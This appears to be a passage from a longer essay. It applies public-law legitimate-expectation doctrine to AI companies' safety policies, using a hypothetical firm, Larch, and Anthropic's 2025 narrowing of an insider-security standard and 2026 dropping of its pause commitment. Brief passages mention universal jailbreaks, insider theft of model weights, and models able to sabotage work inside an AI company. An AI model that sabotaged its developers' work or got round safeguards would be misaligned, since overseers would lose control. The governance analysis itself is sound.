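In *Bancoult (No 2)* (2008) the House of Lords upheld the new ban by three votes to two. Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, did not think Cook had clearly promised a permanent right to live on the islands. Even if he had, Lord Hoffmann thought defence and the cost of resettlement justified breaking the promise. Lord Bingham, dissenting, thought the promise perfectly clear. The islanders later asked the Supreme Court to reopen the decision because the government had not disclosed documents about how the study was prepared. In *R (on the application of Bancoult (No 2)) v Secretary of State* (2016), the court refused by three votes to two. Lord Mance, who had dissented in 2008, wrote the majority judgment.

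The same year, in *The United Policyholders Group and Others v The Attorney General*, the Privy Council rejected a claim by customers of CLICO, a Trinidadian life insurer that got into serious difficulty in the 2009 banking crisis. The government had assured them of its support, but the new government elected in 2010 did not honour that assurance.

Geraldine Finucane had perhaps the clearest promise of all. Members of the security forces colluded with the gunmen who murdered her husband Patrick, a Belfast solicitor, in 1989. The British government promised to hold a public inquiry if a judge recommended one. The judge did, and in 2004 ministers confirmed it would go ahead. In 2011 a new government appointed a lawyer to review the documents instead. A senior official, Jeremy Heywood, had asked in an email whether the Prime Minister really thought it right to "renege" on the commitment.

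The UK Supreme Court's summary of its judgment, *In the matter of an application by Geraldine Finucane for Judicial Review* (2019), records that Finucane had a legitimate expectation of an inquiry. But the government could depart from it if it acted in good faith and on genuine policy grounds, and she had not proved that its decision was a sham. She won on a different point, because the investigations so far had not met the state's human rights duty to investigate the death.

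Finucane's case shows how important records are. The judges could see from ministers' statements and briefing papers of the time that the government had considered its commitment among other factors. In *Paponette* the government had no such records to show.

### American law gives less

American courts generally do not make an agency deliver an outcome it promised. They ask whether the agency explained why it changed its position, whether it followed its own rules until it changed them, and occasionally whether it made a contract.

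*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) is the main authority on how an agency must explain a change of policy. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on live television. In 2004 it stopped, and it later declared two Fox broadcasts from 2002 and 2003 indecent. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the change of policy by five votes to four. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not show that they are better than its reasons for the old one. It must explain in more detail if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. When the case returned in 2012, the court set aside the findings against Fox because the broadcasts predated the new policy and Fox had no fair notice of it.

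Under *Fox*, Larch would need to give the more detailed explanation for its amendment of 6 March. It set its threshold at 50% because it judged a model at that level dangerous, and it now says that a model scoring 56% is not dangerous.

The court applied the requirement about reliance in *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Since 2012, a programme called DACA had let about 700,000 people who arrived in the United States as children stay and work for two years at a time. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security announced that it would end the programme. The government argued that nobody could legitimately rely on DACA because the memo that created it said it conferred no rights. Chief Justice Roberts replied that such disclaimers might weaken people's reliance but did not excuse the department from considering it. The court also disregarded most of the fuller justification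 that a new secretary wrote nine months later, because an agency must defend a decision on the grounds it gave at the time. The department could still end DACA if it considered people's reliance and properly explained its decision.

An agency must follow its own rules until it changes them. Joseph Accardi was fighting deportation, and regulations required an immigration board to use its own judgment in cases like his. He alleged that before the board ruled, the Attorney General had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" to deport that included Accardi. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate the board's decision while the regulations were in force, and that Accardi should have a chance to prove his claim. The Attorney General could have amended the regulations first. Larch would satisfy this principle if it amended its policy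 on 6 March, but not if it did so on 20 March.

A contract gives more protection. During the savings bank crisis of the 1980s, American regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones by letting them count much of the failed bank's shortfall as capital. In 1989 Congress ended this treatment, which left several of the buyers with too little capital to operate legally. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the rule but that the government had to pay damages, because regulators had promised the banks this treatment by contract.

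### Whether these standards suit an AI company

None of this law binds a private AI company when it amends its safety policy. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The relationship between public and private law* (2021) suggests that the divide between public and private law may now be the key structural divide in English law, and *Coughlan* is on the public side. In 2001, residents of Le Court, a care home in Hampshire, challenged its closure much as Coughlan had challenged hers. Mr Justice Burnton held that the charity running Le Court, the Leonard Cheshire Foundation, was not exercising public functions, and the Court of Appeal agreed. A private company's promises bind it, if at all, through contract, consumer law and particular statutes.

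The public-law tests might still be a good way to judge whether a company has behaved well. Lord Justice Laws based the doctrine on the idea that public bodies should deal "straightforwardly and consistently with the public", and a company that publishes commitments to win public trust invites the same expectation. The point about evidence in *Paponette* also applies to companies, since only Larch has the test results that might justify a higher threshold. Having to explain the change takes an honest company little effort, and makes it harder for an impatient one to present a commercial decision as a scientific one.

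English courts sometimes review the decisions of private bodies. In *Datafin* (1987) the Court of Appeal held that it could review the Takeover Panel, which had no statutory powers but policed company takeovers as part of a system the government relied on. The comparison with an AI company is loose, because a company writing rules for itself is not policing a market. It is closer where a government has held back from regulating because companies promised to restrain themselves.

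The main objection is that a health authority has its powers only to serve the public, while a company may lawfully pursue profit. *Coughlan* requires an overriding public interest, and the threat of being overtaken by a rival is not obviously one. Larch could argue that the public is better off if careful developers stay competitive. That may be true, but under *Paponette* Larch would have to produce evidence for it. There is also no court to weigh the competing interests. *Coughlan* was remarkable because judges, rather than the authority, decided what was fair, whereas a company that applies the test to itself judges its own fairness.

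The promise must also be unqualified, and every frontier safety policy provides for its own revision, so a reader can hardly claim a clear promise that a threshold will never move. Sedley's two expectations in *Bhatt Murphy* fit most of these policies better than the promise of a home for life in *Coughlan* does. Under them, Larch should apply its threshold while it is in force, and should not change it in a way that catches out people who relied on it, such as the hospital group that chose Larch's model because of the filters. A specific commitment to stop, like the commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, has a stronger claim to the closer review in *Coughlan* than a test score that everyone expected to change.

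A company might also claim the latitude that courts gave governments in *Bancoult* and *Finucane*. Its policy, like the inquiry promised in *Finucane*, is a statement to the world at large about a matter of great public importance, so the company could argue that any change made in good faith should be allowed. But courts defer to ministers on high policy largely because ministers answer to Parliament and to voters. Larch's executives have no such accountability, so the importance of the subject is a reason to ask Larch for a fuller explanation.

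## Anthropic narrows a security standard days before a release, May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the stricter safeguards that the footnote concerned. The amendment reduced what one of Anthropic's safeguards had to achieve, whereas Larch had moved a threshold on 6 March.

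Versions 1 and 2 of the policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered tiers that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Its earlier models were at ASL-2, which required security that could stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to apply both protections unless it could show that a model was well short of being able to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. But the model had done clearly better on key evaluations than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic could not rule out that need and applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

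| Date | What Anthropic did | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Put version 1.0 into force, with a promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 | 611 |
| 15 October 2024 | Put version 2.0 into force and listed its own shortfalls under version 1.0 | 219 |
| 31 March 2025 | Put version 2.1 into force and dropped the promise about ASL-4 | 52 |
| 14 May 2025 | Put version 2.2 into force and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard | 8 |
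| 22 May 2025 | Announced the ASL-3 protections and released Claude Opus 4 | 0 |

### Which insiders the new footnote left out

The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against several kinds of thieves, including criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and its own employees. The footnote limits the protection required against employees. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled agent of a foreign intelligence service. In version 2.2, it promised to "mitigate basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

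A "sophisticated" insider here is anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An engineer who runs those systems and decides to sell a copy of the weights therefore counts as sophisticated, however crude the theft. The new footnote excludes that engineer from the standard, which the old one did not do. The standard still covers a sales employee with no route to the systems. Someone who has no access today but could request it fits the definitions of both basic and sophisticated risk.

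After 14 May, Anthropic no longer had to show that its controls would stop an insider with access, though the amendment did not require it to remove any protection. In October 2024 it had published non-binding plans for ASL-3 security, which included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights and ending permanent high-level access. Anthropic may have carried out those plans in full.

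People also disagreed about what the footnote covered. In a later online argument about theft by people at the large data-centre companies that host Anthropic's models, a defender of the policy cited the May amendment as evidence that this threat was out of scope. That reading would extend the exclusion to people who do not work for Anthropic. A critic replied that "insiders" plainly meant Anthropic's own employees and perhaps its contractors.

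### Anthropic's reasons, and Greenblatt's objections

Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it was mainly worried about many people using a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to lead to this than theft of the model's weights. It therefore reasoned that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk.

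ASL-3 security also applies to a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The company argued that the main danger was that such a model would sabotage work inside Anthropic, which it could do without being stolen.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change online on 23 May, the day after the release. He doubted that it was minor, because Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights or how many employees could access one. If the change applied to everyone who works with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, it might apply to a large share of the technical staff. He also pointed out that criminal hackers, whom the standard still covers, commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not secure against its own engineers may not be secure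 against these hackers either.

Greenblatt had some sympathy for the argument about weapons, though he thought thieves might want a valuable model for other reasons and then let it spread. He found the argument about AI research much weaker. A model that can replace junior researchers could speed up AI development considerably, so a less careful company or a hostile state would gain a lot by stealing it. ASL-3 security also has to be enough until a model reaches the next threshold, which Anthropic had set at a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

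An earlier amendment strengthens this objection. In October 2024 Anthropic expected that a model able to automate a junior researcher's job would need security against theft by states, which is more than ASL-3 provides. In March 2025 it split that threshold in two and kept the expectation only for the higher one, dramatic acceleration. In May it narrowed ASL-3. Over seven months, the security Anthropic expected for an automated junior researcher fell from a level that would probably stop foreign governments to one that might not stop its own engineers. Anthropic published a reason for each step, but a reader who saw only the May notice would have missed most of the change.

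Greenblatt did not think the amendment had created much immediate danger. He guessed that current AI models with no safeguards would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year, but gave no separate figure for the amendment. He thought that temporarily having somewhat lower security for Opus 4 was not "that big of a deal". He also thought that other companies had worse security commitments, and that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to be dangerous enough for ASL-3. His main complaint was that outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had kept its own rule.

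### What Anthropic probably knew on 14 May

The duty to secure a model begins before its release. Under both versions, once Anthropic concludes that it can't rule out the need for ASL-3, it must store the model with ASL-3 security. If that security is not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If interim measures are impossible too, Anthropic must delete the weights.

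Whether Anthropic broke its policy therefore depends on when it reached that conclusion about Opus 4, a date it did not give when it announced the amendment. Suppose it was 5 May. If Anthropic's security met the old standard, or interim measures made up the shortfall, there was no breach. If its security met only the standard it adopted on 14 May, it was in breach for nine days, just as Larch was in breach when it left its weights unprotected between 2 and 6 March. Version 2.2 would not have excused that breach, because the amendment was not strictly retroactive and had no clause applying the new footnote to earlier conduct.

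Greenblatt suspected a breach because he could not see why else Anthropic would weaken the standard then. But he also listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. It might have found a weakness in a late security review and covered it with interim measures until the rule changed. Or it might have decided which safeguards Opus 4 needed only after 14 May. He hoped this last explanation was wrong, because it would mean Anthropic had made that decision at most eight days before releasing the model.

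Anthropic very probably made this change after it had test results for the model it was about to release. Before releasing a model under ASL-3, the company had to test it, write reports on its capabilities and safeguards, collect comments from its own teams, and send its decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. All of that is hard to fit into eight days, so Anthropic almost certainly had at least preliminary scores when it amended the footnote. The evidence is circumstantial, but Anthropic could easily have corrected the inference by publishing the dates.

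Anthropic described the change on its policy page as a "minor revision" and stated both the old exclusion and the new one. It did not call the change a clarification, and the change was not one. Anthropic met the basic requirements that American courts apply to agencies when they change policy, since it acknowledged the change and gave reasons for it.

Anthropic could also have been less open about the change. The old promise to mitigate "most" insider risk was vague, and another footnote let the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive settle unintended ambiguities by their own judgment. They could have privately interpreted "most" to mean the risk from staff without access to the weights. Amending the text required the board's approval and left a public record, which Greenblatt found.

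### Should a voluntary policy bind like a law?

One reader who replied to Greenblatt was not sure that Anthropic had done anything wrong. The reader argued that companies should not lower a standard at the last minute if they understood the risks well in advance, but that they often learn most about a risk just before they have to act on it. An unbiased company might then reasonably decide that a lower standard is enough. A biased company would lower the standard too, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. The reader took this as a reason to prefer some system other than voluntary policies, but not as a reason to treat voluntary policies as if they were already binding. Doing that might even delay the move to a better system.

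The reader accepted that, on this view, safety policies give less assurance than people commonly think. Their value is that they let people see how a company is weighing safety against other goals at a given moment.

Greenblatt answered that a policy is also useful because people can criticise it before the company applies it, and a last-minute change leaves them no time to do so. He proposed that people should regard a substantial weakening just before a policy applies as somewhat bad by default, especially if the company does not explain it satisfactorily, but he did not want to forbid such changes. Anthropic had explained why it thought the new standard was adequate, but not why it had changed the standard that week. The reader largely agreed, and suggested that companies should state in their policies how they will amend them, perhaps with a short period for public comment.

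Their disagreement turned out to be small, because the case for transparency also counts against the way Anthropic made this change. Outsiders can learn a company's thinking from its policy only if they know what decision the company is facing. People who read the notice on 14 May did not know that Anthropic was about to release its first ASL-3 model, so they had little reason to see the footnote as urgent. Anthropic had announced version 2.0 of the policy more prominently, in a news post titled *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

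Employees were better placed to make the connection, but the amendment also made it harder for them to object. Greenblatt noted that the easiest way for staff to judge security is to ask themselves how easily they could steal the weights. Once the standard excludes people with their level of access, being able to steal the weights easily is no longer evidence that the company has violated it.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy had a stricter rule about the timing of amendments. If a model triggered an ASL-3 evaluation before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to being dangerous, it could write a new test, but it had to amend the policy with the board's approval before resuming training. The rule covered faulty tests, not excessive safeguards, and Anthropic removed it in version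 2.0, when it stopped specifying tests in advance. A similar rule would have suited the security standard too, because a company that has already paused has less to gain by hurrying the amendment.

### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of abandoning a different commitment, in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. When Anthropic wrote version 1.0, it thought it was too early to define the higher levels, so it committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on", with the aim of always having limits in place for the next model. A more exact passage required it to have ASL-4 evaluations before it continued training any model that had triggered the ASL-3 evaluations.

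Anthropic had promised to define evaluations for each AI Safety Level (ASL) before its models reached the level below. It changed this promise in two steps. In October 2024 it redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards; the term had previously also meant a class of models. It still promised to publish the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and to check any ASL-3 model against them, but before deployment instead of before further training. In March 2025 Anthropic added new thresholds and wrote in the changelog that it was dropping the original promise. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

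An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision and the old versions on the company's website. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely updated the article and noted that a redline linked from the version history discussed the change. But he maintained that Anthropic had promised detailed warning-sign evaluations as well as thresholds, and that the policy still lacked the evaluations.

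Both sides were partly right. Version 2.2 has a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and another for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic expected both to require at least ASL-4 security, but left the ASL-4 safeguards to be specified in a future update. One critic who had repeated Lovely's charge withdrew it and apologised after learning that the thresholds existed. The numbering was confusing, because the threshold called "AI R&D-4" requires ASL-3 security, while "AI R&D-5" requires ASL-4.

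The spokesperson's reference to October 2024 was incomplete. Anthropic did not record its decision to drop the promise until March 2025, which suggests that it had regarded the promise as still open until then. Its policy page described the March version as "minor updates clarifying" its thresholds, and mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced. That description may fit the detail added to a threshold, but it does not fit the dropping of a promise. The changelog at the end of the policy did disclose the change.

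A reader of the article on Obsolete suggested a possible defence, that Anthropic had applied ASL-3 only as a precaution, so perhaps it had not really "reached" ASL-3 and the promise had never applied. The wording of version 1.0 makes this doubtful, because the promise applied once a model triggered the ASL-3 evaluations, which Anthropic had designed to go off early, and did not require proof that the model was dangerous. But nobody outside the company can say whether Opus 4 would have triggered the 2023 evaluations.

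The March amendment is also harder to classify by date than the May one, because it came 52 days before the release and Anthropic did not publish what it knew about Opus 4 at that point. It most resembles the amendment of 1 July, which Larch made as its models approached the point at which a duty would begin. Anthropic had done what it promised about ASL-4 under the version in force on 22 May, but only part of what it promised under the 2023 version.

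Lovely argued that a company should clearly flag any change important enough to require consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He also questioned how well the trust was working as a check. TIME had reported that the trust would choose three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors. In a comment under the same article, Lovely called the narrowing of the security standard the "more significant walkback" of the two. That seems right, since Anthropic replaced the ASL-4 promise with thresholds that served some of the same purpose but did not replace the lost protection against insiders.

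### How Anthropic reported its shortfalls in October 2024

Anthropic had been more forthcoming seven months earlier. When it replaced version 1.0, it published a list of four ways it had fallen short of "the full letter" of that version. One was the round of evaluations it finished three days late. Another was that it had replaced the sample tasks in its test of autonomous abilities without amending the policy, though the old text arguably required an amendment.

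The other two shortfalls concerned the quality of the tests. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. An Anthropic researcher later acknowledged online that these tests had significantly understated what the models could do, but said the models were too far below the thresholds for it to matter. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the required safety margin. Version 1.0 called for tests that would trigger while a model's effective training compute was still about a factor of six below the dangerous level.

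Anthropic concluded that none of the four lapses had posed more than minimal risk, and that it needed both more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance. Version 2.0 moved the rules closer to what the company had been doing. Anthropic doubled the interval between evaluations, dropped the fixed margin, and no longer asked the board to approve specific tests in advance. It had practical reasons for these changes. For example, the three-month deadline had pushed its teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. But if a company relaxes each rule it has trouble keeping, its rules will eventually stop constraining it.

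The list of shortfalls limited the damage, because readers could see what Anthropic had missed and judge whether the new rules were corrections or excuses. A similar entry in May 2025 would have needed only the date Anthropic decided it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, and a statement of whether its security met the version 2.1 standard on that date. Anthropic included neither in its notice of the amendment.

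## Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic put version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into force, withdrawing its promise to stop making its models more powerful if its safeguards fell behind. The policy was best known for this promise, and most of its provisions existed to apply it. Withdrawing it was a larger change than the amendment of May 2025, which had narrowed one footnote.

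### What Anthropic had promised

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed, in bold on the second page, to pause scaling or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures its models called for. If a model that had triggered a pause turned out to be close to the dangerous level, training could not resume until the company had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep supplying its partners with older models during it.

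Apart from amending the policy, Anthropic could depart from its commitment only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would publish its reasons as far as possible. A commercial rival with poor safeguards would hardly have qualified. In a footnote about measuring risk, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

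In version 2.0, Anthropic widened this exception in a footnote to section 7.1.7. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the new exception applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The exception no longer required an emergency or prior consultation with governments. Yet Anthropic wrote in its summary of version 2.0 that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, which gave readers little reason to look for a wider exception in a footnote.

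### What version 3.0 put in its place

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. It aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations but does not commit to following them if other developers don't.

| If AI can... | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones | Make a strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
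| help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise governments on detecting the threat | Make the same argument to a higher standard, probably with security against state hackers |
| sabotage important work from inside an organisation | Publish what it knows about its models' abilities and behaviour, and how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
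| automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Research extreme security measures, log and analyse all critical AI development, and publish the findings with outside review | Show that neither state hackers nor the company's own most trusted staff could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that it is unlikely to cause one by itself |

Two new kinds of document accompany the policy. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic will publicly grade its own progress on these goals and will "strive to avoid" lowering them just because it can't meet them. Anthropic will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal models that pose significantly more risk. Each report must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a decision to go ahead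 depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model at the research-automation level and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a model at the research-automation level and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, in which case the delay lasts until Anthropic can do the same. Anthropic itself decides whether either situation applies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

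Anthropic changed the starting point for its future safeguards but did not remove any already in place. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals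 to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to make a strong case for action.

Governments had also done less than Anthropic expected, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards Anthropic had envisaged for the most capable models looked impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

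In the policy, Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told an interviewer that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan denied that the change was a U-turn. He said that if all its competitors were openly doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic was committed to doing as well or better.

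Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, published a defence of the change on the day it was made. He was most concerned about how the old rules affected Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Under version 2, if the company declared that a model could dramatically accelerate AI research, people generally understood that it would have to protect the weights against state hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that level of security in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the business so much that it amounted to a pause. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore badly damage the company and, he thought, do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount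 of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the capability or that the safeguards would be good enough. He did not think Anthropic had judged anything unreasonably so far, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

He also thought the old policy had worked only when its targets were difficult but achievable. The ASL-3 requirement to resist jailbreaks had made many departments work together on something they would otherwise have neglected. The ASL-4 goals were so distant that staff could only try projects unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope they would not have to meet the standard soon.

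Karnofsky argued against keeping the promise and using the exception if the time came, because staff would then have had two conflicting plans. He also doubted that invoking the exception would alarm the public, and feared it would instead teach other AI companies that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. That worry also applies to version 3.0, though Anthropic gave its reasons before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

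### The promise as staff described it

Few critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objected to how its employees had described the policy. He wrote that they had told him more than a dozen times that it bound them to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state hackers. Habryka had replied that such protection was impossible and that the company would change the standard before it had to meet it. He recalled that almost everyone he spoke to at Anthropic dismissed this, and that none of them told him the commitment depended on other companies adopting similar policies.

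In the best-documented exchange, from 2023, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear under what conditions Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence in bold, and said he was disappointed by such "exceedingly lazy takes". He added that the security requirements could trigger a pause on their own.

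After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had been answering a claim about what the text said, and that the text did state the conditions. He had not been discussing whether Anthropic might change them. He also said he had always thought the policies would work mainly by turning into regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely. Habryka replied that the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and that this ultimately depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. He compared Anthropic to a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then amends its privacy policy and shares them.

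Hubinger's explanation fits his literal words, but the critic wanted to predict what Anthropic would do, and the possibility that it would drop the conditions was highly relevant to that. Hubinger may not have expected Anthropic to drop them. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause at some point, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question.

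Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement, conceded that much of the first version's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments. He called this poor judgement and counted himself among those responsible, but he thought critics had taken Hubinger's comment out of context.

Thomas also said that many staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. Karnofsky began pushing for the change the next month. Anthropic then published versions 2.1 and 2.2, both with the commitment to pause, so for about a year outsiders kept reading a promise that people inside the company were working to replace. A person deciding whether to join Anthropic in late 2025 would have wanted to know about the proposal, although a company can't announce every change it considers,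 and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved this one only very shortly before its release.

The commenter aysja disputed Karnofsky's view that a policy of this kind was always likely to change dramatically. aysja wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the commitment to pause, which many saw as the main point of the policy. aysja also thought that Karnofsky's account of pressure weakened his case. If a company is tempted to misjudge its models because a pause would hurt it, aysja argued, that is a reason to doubt that it can govern itself, and Anthropic had responded by removing the commitment to pause. Karnofsky answered that feeling psychological pressure does not prove a failure of governance. His point is reasonable, but the new policy removes only part of the pressure, because Anthropic could still lose customers or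 face stricter regulation if it admitted that a model was very dangerous.

Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change openly, but thought it should still face consequences for breaking promises people had relied on. He pointed out that the old exception covered a rival reaching a dangerous level first, whereas Anthropic was now willing to get there first. The appendix on competitors partly addresses this by requiring Anthropic to delay if it is clearly ahead at the research-automation level, but the requirement ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

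### How the GovAI analysts changed their view

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively. They thought Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the commitment to pause. Breaking the commitment would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They thought Anthropic would not face the same reaction if it admitted to a high risk in a report and justified the release anyway.

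They became more positive as they studied the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the exception had made its commitment conditional anyway. They compared three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else in return. They preferred the last because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments Anthropic would not follow. They also valued the Risk Reports, since no other leading AI company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

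Williams and Freund still criticized Anthropic for setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to leave out of its public reports. They said it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve every release above a certain capability. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

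Their argument for honesty is persuasive as a comparison of policies, but the temptation they saw in the second option remains under version 3.0, because Anthropic may still justify a release by arguing that its share of the risk is small. The main improvement is that Anthropic must publish that argument and get the board and the trust to approve it. Their comparison leaves open what Anthropic owed to people who had believed the original promise.

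### Applying the legitimate-expectation test

Under the *Coughlan* test, a public body may need an overriding public interest to break a clear promise. The test does not bind private companies, but it is still useful here because someone can think both that Anthropic was right to change course and that it treated people unfairly.

**Was the promise clear?** The 2023 text was clear that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind, and Anthropic wrote that it wanted the document to establish "clear expectations and accountability". It was much less clear when the duty would begin, since that depended on tests Anthropic had yet to write and safety levels it had yet to define. Thomas said the early versions had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". Someone who joined the company in 2023 also had a stronger promise than someone who joined in 2025, when the wider exception was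 in force.

**Did the power to amend qualify the commitment to pause?** Karnofsky stressed that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That warning is in the version 2 exception, which Anthropic did not invoke in February 2026. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, had "not yet arisen", and it used its general power of amendment instead. In 2023 it had told readers to expect mostly incremental updates, such as a new safety level or modified tests, and had mentioned "a substantial loosening" only for an extreme emergency. Under the standard in *Paponette*, which is how the people addressed would reasonably have understood the words, a reader could expect the details to change and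 the pause to remain.

The power to amend defeats any claim that the commitment to pause would last forever, as it did for the compensation scheme in *Bhatt Murphy*, but it does not excuse a lack of notice. Anthropic announced the new policy on the day it took effect. Karnofsky had privately shown previews to some outsiders and received many questions, but the general public had no chance to comment on a draft. Anthropic's policy page links to redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which changed the most. Karnofsky considered the change urgent because the old rules were distorting safety work every day. After a year of preparation, though, a few weeks of public comment would have added little delay.

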